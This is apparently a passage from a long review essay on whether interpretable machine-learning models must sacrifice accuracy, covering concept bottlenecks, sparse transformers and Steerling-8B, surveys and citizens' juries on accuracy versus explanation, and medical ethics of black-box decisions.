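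More data help a flexible model only if there are further patterns to find. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, symbolic regression did very well on small samples but worse than other methods on larger ones. Its formulas stayed short however much data it had, probably because the selection rule penalised length too heavily. A scorecard limited to five lines would have the same problem. Black-box models are therefore likely to have the largest accuracy advantage where many variables interact and there are enough cases to learn those interactions.

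### What a small gap costs

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found that the gap between black-box and interpretable models can depend on the measure used. They used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and records of 21,613 homes around Seattle to predict which would sell for at least $645,000. On both tasks, the most accurate black-box model was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best interpretable model.

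But a school that can tutor only a quarter of its students, or a tax office that can inspect only a quarter of homes, needs to know whether a model ranks the right quarter at the top. So the team also measured how often the models were right about the cases they ranked highest. For students, XGBoost and logistic regression were both right 77% of the time. For homes, XGBoost was right 85% of the time and the best interpretable model 78%. If assessors visited 1,000 of the highest-ranked homes, using XGBoost would lead them to about 70 more of the right ones.

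Whether a gap matters therefore depends on what the organisation does with the predictions. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, a gap of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions. The lender has to weigh these against mistakes that the test score doesn't include, such as typing errors in a long form or a pattern like the one for asthma. An interpretable model makes some of those mistakes easier to find. The accuracy gap on past data is easier to measure than the effect of those mistakes, but it may be smaller.

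### Are the interpretable models easier to understand?

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy carefully but simply assume that the models are interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts the terms in linear models and the nodes in decision trees, but compares these counts only within each family of models because terms and nodes have no common unit.

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, do use the same measures for every kind of model. They count

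1. the share of the available variables that the model uses;
2. the share of possible pairs that interact;
3. the share of variables whose effect sometimes goes up and sometimes down.

Their software then searches for models that are accurate and have low counts. It found some that matched or beat XGBoost and the EBM on both accuracy and the counts. The counts are sensible, but Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a model with low counts can still be complex. For example, the small network at Ben's bank uses only three variables, with one interacting pair and no variable whose effect changes direction. But telling Ben only about his missed payments could still mislead him.

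Koike makes a similar complaint about GAMs with pairwise terms. Researchers count them as interpretable because anyone can plot the terms, but the plots are often so jagged that an expert can't compare them with what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only smooth, single-peaked surfaces. With 15 of these, the error on bike rentals was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the plain GAM and 49.4 for the GAM with unrestricted pairs. So even among models that count as interpretable, one that is easier to interpret can be less accurate.

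Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models by recruiting 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model, in random order, each with an overview that ranked its most important variables. The interpretable model was either a decision tree or a linear model, and participants also saw the tree or the formula. The black box was a random forest, and some participants also saw a SHAP chart for it. Participants then predicted the model's output for one student or home, named the variable that mattered most to the model overall, and rated how well they understood the model.

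On average, people did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes on either task, and they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the top variable was the most important, which was not always true. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, people who saw the long formula were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw no formula.

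A result with no significant difference doesn't prove that the models were equally clear. Each person in the study did each task only once per model, and some misread the second task and named the variable that mattered most for the particular student or home. The accuracy results also need care, because participants didn't see the XGBoost model that did so well on homes. They saw a random forest, which was right for 78% of its top-ranked homes, the same as the decision tree.

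The tasks also require little understanding. Someone who knows which variables matter most can often guess a yes-or-no output without knowing how the model combines them. An outsider with a list of those variables could probably guess that Ben's bank would refuse him, but not what Ben would have to change.

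## How much performance is lost on images and language?

Every column in a bank's records already has a meaning, so a scorecard can be both short and informative. Pictures and sentences have no such columns. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that you can swap any two columns of a table without losing information, but swapping pixels or words does lose information. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that adds up points for each word gives them the same score.

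Pixels are harder for a model that adds up a separate term for each input. If two neighbouring pixels are each either light (1) or dark (0), there is an edge between them when exactly one is light. This is the function that the two-input network computes, and no sum of separate terms can reproduce it. A model could add a term for each neighbouring pair, but a cat's ear consists of many edges in a certain arrangement, and it can be anywhere in the picture. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, nearly every pixel changes, but the picture still shows a cat.

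A short list of variables explains almost nothing about an image or a passage of text, so the model has to learn its own concepts from the raw input. To make the model interpretable, its builders have to make those concepts readable, and the loss in accuracy depends on how they do it.

### "This looks like that"

Bird-watchers identify a sparrow by comparing its head and wing bars with those of sparrows they have seen. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that does something similar for 200 species of bird.

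1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell with a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each species, and keeps the best match for each prototype. The similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant. It is large for a close match and near zero for a poor one.
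3. A weighted sum of the similarities gives each species a score.

During training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training photograph of the same species, so users can see it. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the software matched the head to a stored head (similarity 6.5) and the wing to a stored wing (4.4). Unlike a saliency map, these matches are part of the calculation that identifies the species.

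Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six image networks and compared each version with the unrestricted original. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points higher than the original's to 3.5 points lower. It was higher on the two weakest networks and lower on the other four. The best unrestricted network reached 82.3%, compared with 80.2% for the best single ProtoPNet.

On photographs cropped to the bird, adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best published results. The comparison favors ProtoPNet, because combining three unrestricted networks would probably have raised their accuracy too. On uncropped photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best rival.

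ProtoPNet is also only partly readable. A user can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or something in the background. A deep network still produces the numbers being compared.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions with words instead of pictures. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a list of concepts chosen by people and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the networks predicted the severity of arthritis from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For birds, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that entry, which changes the predicted severity.

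The two stages can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of the already trained first stage. In joint training, both stages learn together, and training may change the first stage's concepts to improve the final answer.

| Model | Birds misidentified | Error on arthritis severity |
|---|---|---|
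| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |

Koh and colleagues report no overall trade-off. That is fair for the knees, but they were an easy case because radiologists use those same ten concepts to grade the arthritis. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 points.

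The method also needs somebody to label the concepts in the training pictures. The bird labels were unreliable, so the team gave every bird the attributes that most birds of its species had. A network trained on such labels learns to report black wings for a crow even if the wings are out of view.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

Joint training did much better on birds than independent training. This may be partly because of concept leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the first stage gives "black wings" a score of 0.97 for one and 0.91 for the other. A reader sees only that both have black wings, but the second stage can learn to tell the species apart by the difference in scores.

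Independent training prevents the second stage from learning such codes, because that stage trains only on the true labels. Joint training allows them, and Koh and colleagues gave each bird attribute only a hundredth of the weight of the species in the training objective. They did not measure how much of the 4.1-point advantage came from leakage. The joint model also predicted the attributes slightly more accurately than the independent one, but this doesn't rule out leakage, since predictions of 0.97 and 0.91 both count as correct.

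A model can also contain hidden information without using it much. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested concept models on artificial pictures of robots, with foot shape left out of the list of concepts. One of the models, CEM, represents each concept with several numbers instead of a single score. A simple classifier could recover the shape of unfamiliar feet from those numbers with 99% accuracy, but CEM itself made little use of this information. Finding extra information inside a model is therefore not enough to show that leakage affects its answers.

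More recent methods need no hand-labelled concepts and have smaller reported losses. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a bottleneck model that learns from a black-box "teacher" and adds concepts where accuracy requires them. The model reached the teacher's accuracy on all six image datasets tested, generally with far fewer concepts than four rival methods. This is good evidence that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy on image classification, but a stronger network might beat both the model and its teacher. The readability score used in the test measures how consistent each concept is, which doesn't establish that a person would understand the concepts or that no other information leaks through them.

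### Language models with most connections removed

Sorting pictures into categories is a narrow task, but a language model has to handle grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else, so nobody can write a short list of the concepts it needs. Researchers have instead tried to change the network so that the concepts it learns are easier to find.

An early attempt was SoLU, or softmax linear units, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of a total in which large values count exponentially more. If four neurons each have a value of 1, each keeps 0.25. If one has a value of 4 and the others 0, it keeps about 3.8. Spreading a concept over many neurons therefore weakens it, and training tends to concentrate it in a few. More neurons had a recognisable meaning, with little loss of performance, but the researchers also found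 signs that the change made other concepts harder to find.

SoLU limits how many neurons are strongly active, but each neuron can still have thousands of connections. In November 2025, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for removing most of these connections. The researchers trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, the software kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. It gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, which is what happens in superposition.

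To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The average circuit in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the average circuit in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

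Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. Python programmers can open a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, and must close it with the same kind. The circuit for matching the closing mark had nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention layer copied the second neuron's value to the place where the text ended.

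Another circuit tracked whether a list was inside another list by averaging the number of opening brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than a single bracket in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on a long nested list, and it did. So did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unknown mistake is strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, although they chose their three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a working day on each.

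*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights and found that a substantial share of the nonzero ones could be explained, a far larger share than in ordinary models. The paper also reports that a large fraction of all the parameters have explanations, but this is less impressive because the total includes weights that are zero.

### What the sparse models cost

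Gao and colleagues found that when they kept the total number of parameters fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. When they made the model wider and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. A wider model has more possible connections to choose from, and each neuron has fewer of them. A developer can therefore improve both by training a larger model, but has to trade one for the other if the model's size is fixed.

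Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because the training software still calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have begun to train sparse models as translations of existing ordinary ones, which would avoid replacing the ordinary model, but have tried this only on very small models.

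Seet and colleagues think hardware is part of the difficulty. Today's chips exchange huge amounts of data quickly, which favours networks in which everything connects to everything. They propose "localised" machines, whose parts would communicate less but each do more complicated work, with a penalty for combining many variables. They have not trained such a model, and most of the hardware they consider expressive enough is still speculative. Giving each part more complicated work may also move some of the complexity inside the parts. The brain, their main example, is localised in this sense and is still hard to interpret.

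### A language model that adds up concepts

The company Guide Labs left most of the network unchanged in its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that a model can be made readable with little loss of performance. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, who also worked on the tests of saliency maps, promotes the model in *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024).

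Steerling is an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, with a concept bottleneck just before the output. The bottleneck rebuilds the network's internal state as a sum of three parts, so that

score of a token = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which the company's software used to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The model finds the unknown concepts itself, and there are about three times as many of them. For each token, the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, and their contributions add up exactly.

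Exact addition makes only the last step readable. It doesn't explain why the transformer activated those concepts, and Guide Labs' summary of the report (2026) calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model". Named and unknown concepts together account for about 88% of the output by the company's measure, so the named ones alone account for less. When the company tried removing the remainder, it found that the model lost too much ability. This is direct evidence that making even this one step fully readable would have reduced performance.

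Leakage is a danger here too. To discourage it, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels about half the time or more during the main training run. They phased this out in the next stage because the finished model must use its own predictions. A critic in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if it didn't use those concepts to make its decisions.

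The company's experiments partly answer this. When the researchers boosted a chosen concept, its presence in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the concepts affect the output. The text also became less fluent, and asking for the concept in the prompt gave a better balance between the concept's presence and fluency. But a concept that has the intended effect when boosted may still carry extra information when the model uses it normally.

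### Does readability cost more as models grow?

Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of small models, with and without the bottleneck, at several levels of computing power. They conclude that the bottleneck reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. In their fits, the models with a bottleneck improved slightly faster with scale, probably because the bottleneck hurt the smallest ones most. It made up 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling.

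The pairs are a fair comparison, but even the largest used roughly a thousandth of the computing power that Steerling did. The company compared the full-size Steerling with other developers' models instead. The averages below come from seven benchmarks for the basic models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling | Basic model | Instruction-trained |
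|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers on average. That is accurate for the basic models, but the two weakest peers lower the average. LLaDA is perhaps the best comparison, because it also generates text by filling in masked words. It used twice as much compute as Steerling and scored ten points higher. After instruction training, LLaDA was 21 points ahead.

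Some of this loss came from mistakes in training rather than from making the model readable. Madsen and colleagues found that they had masked too much of the text late in training, which damaged the model's general knowledge, and had included too little mathematics and code. A second stage of training repaired some of this. Nobody can say how many of the lost points are due to the bottleneck without a version of Steerling that has the same data and the same mistakes but no bottleneck.

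### The distance to the leading models

The models in that table are small and old. Today's leading models do research-level mathematics, while Steerling, the largest of these readable models, solved 8% of the problems in a standard mathematics benchmark. It scored 46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%.

This gap is weak evidence that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. The leading models have had far more computing power, data and engineering work, and an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model given the same training as Steerling would also be far behind them. But nobody has yet demonstrated an interpretable model as capable as the systems people use, so a company that wants that capability today has to accept a black box.

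The better evidence for a trade-off comes from experiments that changed only one thing. Setting more weights to zero made OpenAI's models worse at a given size, and removing the remainder made Steerling worse. These losses come from two particular methods, and a better method might avoid them. So far, the size of the trade-off seems to depend on how much of the network a method makes readable. Prototypes, concept bottlenecks and Steerling make the last steps readable and often lose only a few points, or none. Sparse models make every connection readable, but need at least a hundred times the computing power to perform as well as ordinary models.

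Gao and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that capable models do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, no amount of computing power would make a fully readable model equally good at those tasks. The researchers hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

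## Which does the public choose when accuracy and explanation conflict?

Whether people will accept a black-box model in return for accuracy depends mostly on what the model is used to decide. In studies that make them choose, members of the public lean towards accuracy for medical decisions but are divided about hiring and criminal justice, where many would rather have an explanation. Their answers also depend on how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation and whose position they imagine themselves in.

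### Explanations are popular when they cost nothing

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Of these, 61% said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could get information on how it had made decisions about them, and 65% said the same about having a procedure for appealing those decisions.

Nussberger and colleagues asked about particular uses of AI in seven studies with 2,475 people from the US and the UK. In the first, 170 Americans read short descriptions of real applications and rated how important it was that each AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) through 3 (moderately) to 5 (extremely). The median was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between AIs that took the decision and those that only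 advised a person. Average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68 in two further samples, which matched the US and UK populations in age, race and gender.

The average rating was 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high and 0.49 points higher when the AI was allocating something scarce. High stakes and scarcity usually go together in real applications, so the team varied them separately in five invented cases. In one, an AI allocated vaccines against a mild or a deadly flu, with plenty of doses or very few.

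Another 261 Americans rated how important explanations were for models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The average rating was at least 3.72 at every accuracy level, and only slightly lower for the more accurate models. This suggests that people want explanations for more than protection against a bad model, although even a model that is right 90% of the time makes plenty of mistakes.

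### A choice between two extremes

None of these participants had to choose between accuracy and explanation. To make people choose, the team gave 112 Americans a slider that ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Each person set the slider for every version of the five cases. In a larger study, 1,344 people each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. In the table, zero is the middle of the slider and negative numbers show a preference for accuracy.

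| | 112 people, who saw every version | 1,344 people, who saw one version each |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Shift with high stakes | −0.42 (d = 0.12) | −0.28 (d = 0.06) |
| Shift with scarcity | −0.30 (d = 0.09) | −0.15 (d = 0.03) |

On average, people preferred accuracy, and they preferred it more strongly under the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important. These results are compatible because someone may care more about both when a decision could kill people, and the slider shows only which concern grew more.

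The shifts are small, though. The figure d is normally the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. The published values seem too low by that definition, because the team's other figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would make d about 0.20 for stakes and 0.11 for scarcity in the larger study. Depending on which value of d is right, a random person from the high-stakes group would lean further towards accuracy than a random person from the low-stakes group only 52 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% if stakes had no effect. In a further experiment that didn't mention how much stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity had no significant effect.

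The overall preference for accuracy is also modest. The averages are only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle, so many people probably preferred explainability.

Positions on this slider are also hard to interpret. An AI that is never right is useless even if people understand it perfectly, so people had good reason to move away from that end however much they valued explanations. No real system is at either end, and the slider doesn't show how many extra mistakes people would have to accept to get an explanation. Someone who set it slightly towards accuracy might still choose a scorecard over a neural network that was one percentage point more accurate.

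The instructions may also have affected the answers. Participants read that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, which is frequently untrue for tabular data. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer "mistakes", a word that Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge may have made accuracy seem more valuable. The larger sample was representative in age, race and gender, but about 63% had at least a four-year degree, a far higher share than in the US population.

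### Five days in a citizens' jury

People who set a slider in an online survey may not have thought about the matter before. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries that each had five days to consider it. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry heard expert witnesses, questioned them and discussed the evidence in small groups. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the population of England and had no special knowledge of AI. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 said they were not comfortable leaving more decisions entirely to automated systems.

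The jurors considered four uses of AI and voted in secret for one of three systems in each case. The first was less accurate than a human expert, but people could follow all of its reasoning. The second was as accurate as the expert, and people could see which variables mattered but not how. The third was a deep learning system that was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

| Use | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
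|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke and kidney cases, the jurors chose accuracy mainly because it saves lives and avoids wasting organs. They also noted that doctors don't normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke. One group compared getting a kidney to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Thirteen jurors thought it at least fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that offered any.

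Jurors saw recruitment differently because they did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job. They thought a more accurate system would mainly help the recruitment company's reputation, while an explanation would help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to work on and people to be able to find and challenge bias. Several doubted that an AI could judge anything as complicated as whether someone will reoffend. One wrote that accuracy mattered less there "because the data [are] so subjective anyway".

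That remark suggests that some jurors did not believe the accuracy figure, so they were not really giving up accuracy for an explanation. A doctor can usually establish later whether a patient had a stroke, but a company never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and police records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime. If a model's measured accuracy may only reflect past prejudice, people lose less by choosing a model with a lower score and have more need to see how the model works.

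The juries have several weaknesses as evidence. Their organisers chose accuracy levels that would make the choice clear, and did not try to match how real systems perform. A juror who wanted a full explanation of a stroke diagnosis had to accept a system that was worse than a human expert. Jurors could not choose a system that was both accurate and explained, though van der Veer and colleagues point out that simple models sometimes provide both.

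The witnesses differed too. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports stroke survivors. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone subject to the systems' decisions. At least one juror cited the medical testimony as a reason, saying that most stroke patients reportedly don't ask how doctors diagnosed them. So the contrast between medicine and the other cases may be partly due to the choice of witnesses.

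Discussion within a jury may also have influenced the votes. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Two juries are too few to tell whether this difference came from the jurors themselves or from their discussions.

### How much accuracy people will give up

An experiment at Saarland University avoids the problem of different witnesses. For *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), 468 people, mostly in the UK, imagined that they were choosing a system for an organisation. The choice was always the same:

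- 75% accuracy with full transparency,
- 85% accuracy with partial transparency,
- 95% accuracy with no transparency.

Participants chose from the same three systems, and only the intended use varied. Some chose a system to diagnose an eye disease, and others chose one to screen job applicants, score borrowers or select offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The choices, scored 1, 2 and 3, had an average of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 0.82, which means that about a third of participants chose each system.

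Medicine again stood out. The researchers' statistical model implies that about 43% of people chose the most accurate system for the eye disease, compared with about 30% for the other three uses. So the difference between domains doesn't depend on the juries' witnesses, though it is much smaller here, and even in medicine most people gave up some accuracy for some transparency. These participants could have been so much less keen on accuracy than the jurors because a missed eye disease is less frightening than a missed stroke, because they spent about two minutes on the choice, or because they heard from no patients. The two studies agree fairly well on hiring and criminal justice, where between a fifth and a third of people in each study chose the unexplained system.

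The domain, the wording and whether people expected to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoy exploring technology tended to choose transparency.

Hunsicker and colleagues also tested whether wording matters. They told half the participants that the systems were right in 75%, 85% or 95% of cases, and the other half that they were wrong in 25%, 15% or 5%. They expected the error wording to push people towards the most accurate system. The difference was in that direction, but small enough to be due to chance. This slightly eases the concern that the word "mistakes" in Nussberger's instructions influenced participants' choices, though a moderate effect is still possible. Participants who read about accuracy did trust their chosen system more than those who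 read about the equivalent errors, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

The first and last of these systems were 20 points apart. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) used the gaps between actual models, some of them much smaller. In the study, 154 people saw predictions about income, credit and reoffending. For each case, they chose between a short readable rule and a black box, knowing the estimated accuracy of both. About 80% were willing to use the rule if its accuracy was up to 4% lower in relative terms, for example 76.8% instead of 80%. At a loss of 5%, about another fifth of the participants switched to the black box. At least 30% still chose the rule when it was 25% less accurate.

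Most of these participants were students of computer science or business, so they don't represent the public well. Still, their answers were surprisingly close to the Saarland results, where about a third of participants accepted a drop from 95% to 75% accuracy, a relative loss of 21%. Both studies suggest that people differ widely, and that a sizeable minority want an explanation even if it means much lower accuracy. If the public also resembles Pan's students when the loss is small, most people would choose the interpretable model when the gap is only a point or two, as it often is for tabular data.

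One survey result seems to contradict the general preference for accuracy. NatCen, whose panel the Ada Lovelace Institute used, reports that the British public put explainability first when asked to trade it against accuracy. The survey used a large random national sample, so it is better evidence about the British public than any of the online experiments. The results may differ partly because participants were asked different questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists its question under AI decision-making in general, whereas a juror thinking about a stroke had a particular patient in mind. People who are asked about AI in general may think of benefit claims or job applications, where the juries and the Saarland participants also gave explanation more weight. An average over all uses of AI is therefore a poor guide to what people want from a particular use.

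### Taking the patient's side

People who answer surveys are usually bystanders, and they may want something different when the decision is about them. In 2026, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Krügel presented an online experiment in *Ensuring Value-Based Patient Autonomy* in which people judged AI medical risk assessments as a neutral observer, an affected patient or a physician. Those in the patient role preferred accuracy more strongly than neutral observers. A second summary of the work, *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions* (Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz), reports that the "patients" preferred accuracy more than people in the other roles.

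The researchers suggest that there may be an "empathy gap" between patients and the people who lead public debate about AI, who are mostly unaffected. The conference summaries don't give the number of participants or the size of the difference, and the participants were only imagining that they were ill. In an exploratory comparison, Nussberger and colleagues found no difference between patients and the people responsible for a decision in how important they thought interpretability was. Those participants didn't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, however, so both results could be right.

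The direction of the effect may also be specific to medicine. A patient wants the right diagnosis above all, and usually has a doctor to talk to. A borrower who has just been refused a loan may care more about finding out why. The study with observers and patients didn't cover lending.

Experiments in which people choose between complete products show more of what patients value. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu et al., 2026) describes one in which 340 American patients compared pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight kinds of information, and patients said which app they would trust more and which they would rather use. High accuracy, regulatory approval, a check by the patient's own doctor and evidence that the app improved on usual care each made patients 14 to 19%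 more likely to trust it. Details of data privacy and safety management mattered less.

The eight did not include how the app reached its results, so the experiment doesn't show how patients would weigh an explanation against accuracy. It does show that other assurances can build trust. A patient who can't follow the app's reasoning may be satisfied if their doctor has checked the result. Similarly, the jurors wanted doctors to deliver the kidney decision and answer questions about it.

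Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 experiments of this kind, published between 2021 and 2026, with patients, clinicians and the public. These covered 30 uses of AI in health care. In 17 of them, effectiveness mattered more to participants than anything else on offer. This supports the view that performance usually comes first in medicine, but the method has a weakness. An attribute's importance is

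(difference in appeal between its best and worst level) / (sum of these differences for all attributes),

so it depends on the levels the researchers choose. If one device detects 60% of cases and another 95%, accuracy will look very important. If they detect 93% and 95%, it may hardly matter to people. The slider and the juries had the same problem, because they also offered large differences in accuracy.

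### Explanations people would rather not see

These studies all asked people what they would want, whereas *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) observed what people did when an explanation was available for free. Its participants, who numbered 2,512 according to Recruiting News Network, acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, each person considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. They could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, whether to see an explanation of it.

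About 80% of participants looked at the prediction, but only about 45% looked at the explanation. Participants who earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid were more likely to look at the prediction than those who received a fixed bonus. But in a version that presented the explanation as a check for fairness, they were also about ten percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This ten-point difference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details.

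Some explanations revealed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being non-white or female, and participants who saw this were more likely to override its recommendation, which could cost them their bonus. Chan interprets participants' avoidance of the explanations as wilful ignorance. The avoidance depended on both pay and demographics, which is good evidence for this interpretation, because people who were merely bored by explanations would have skipped them in every version.

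Other participants disapproved. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of Chan's paper, reports that they could fine loan officers who had a stake in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. The average fine was 13.3% of the officer's earnings, and it was about 50% larger for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the recommendation.

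Everyone in this experiment could have both accuracy and an explanation, so it did not test which they would choose. It is evidence about the people who use a model, and their lack of interest in explanations doesn't mean that borrowers feel the same way. If staff at Ben's bank earned a bonus for each loan repaid, they might not read the explanations, while Ben would want to know whether the model had treated him unfairly. Surveys of the public are therefore also a poor guide to whether staff will use the explanations they receive.

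People may also undervalue an explanation because they don't see what it is for. In a second experiment, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, since anyone who knew the gap had caused the rating could now discount the rating. But the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only when the researchers took participants through this reasoning.

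## Is accuracy enough, or is an explanation owed?

Even if everyone preferred accuracy, Ben's bank might still owe him its reasons, just as a court owes a defendant its reasons whether or not the public wants to read them. Philosophers, doctors and lawmakers disagree about when good test results are enough. Thorough testing can often show that a model is safe to use even if nobody can explain it. Testing is much less help to someone who thinks the model got their case wrong, and the legal duties to explain exist mainly for people in that position.

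### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London uses such examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that doctors normally require evidence that a treatment works, but not an explanation of how. He would apply the same standard to diagnostic models, and wouldn't reject an accurate one for being opaque.

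London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism can't replace a test. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. In a later randomised trial, patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

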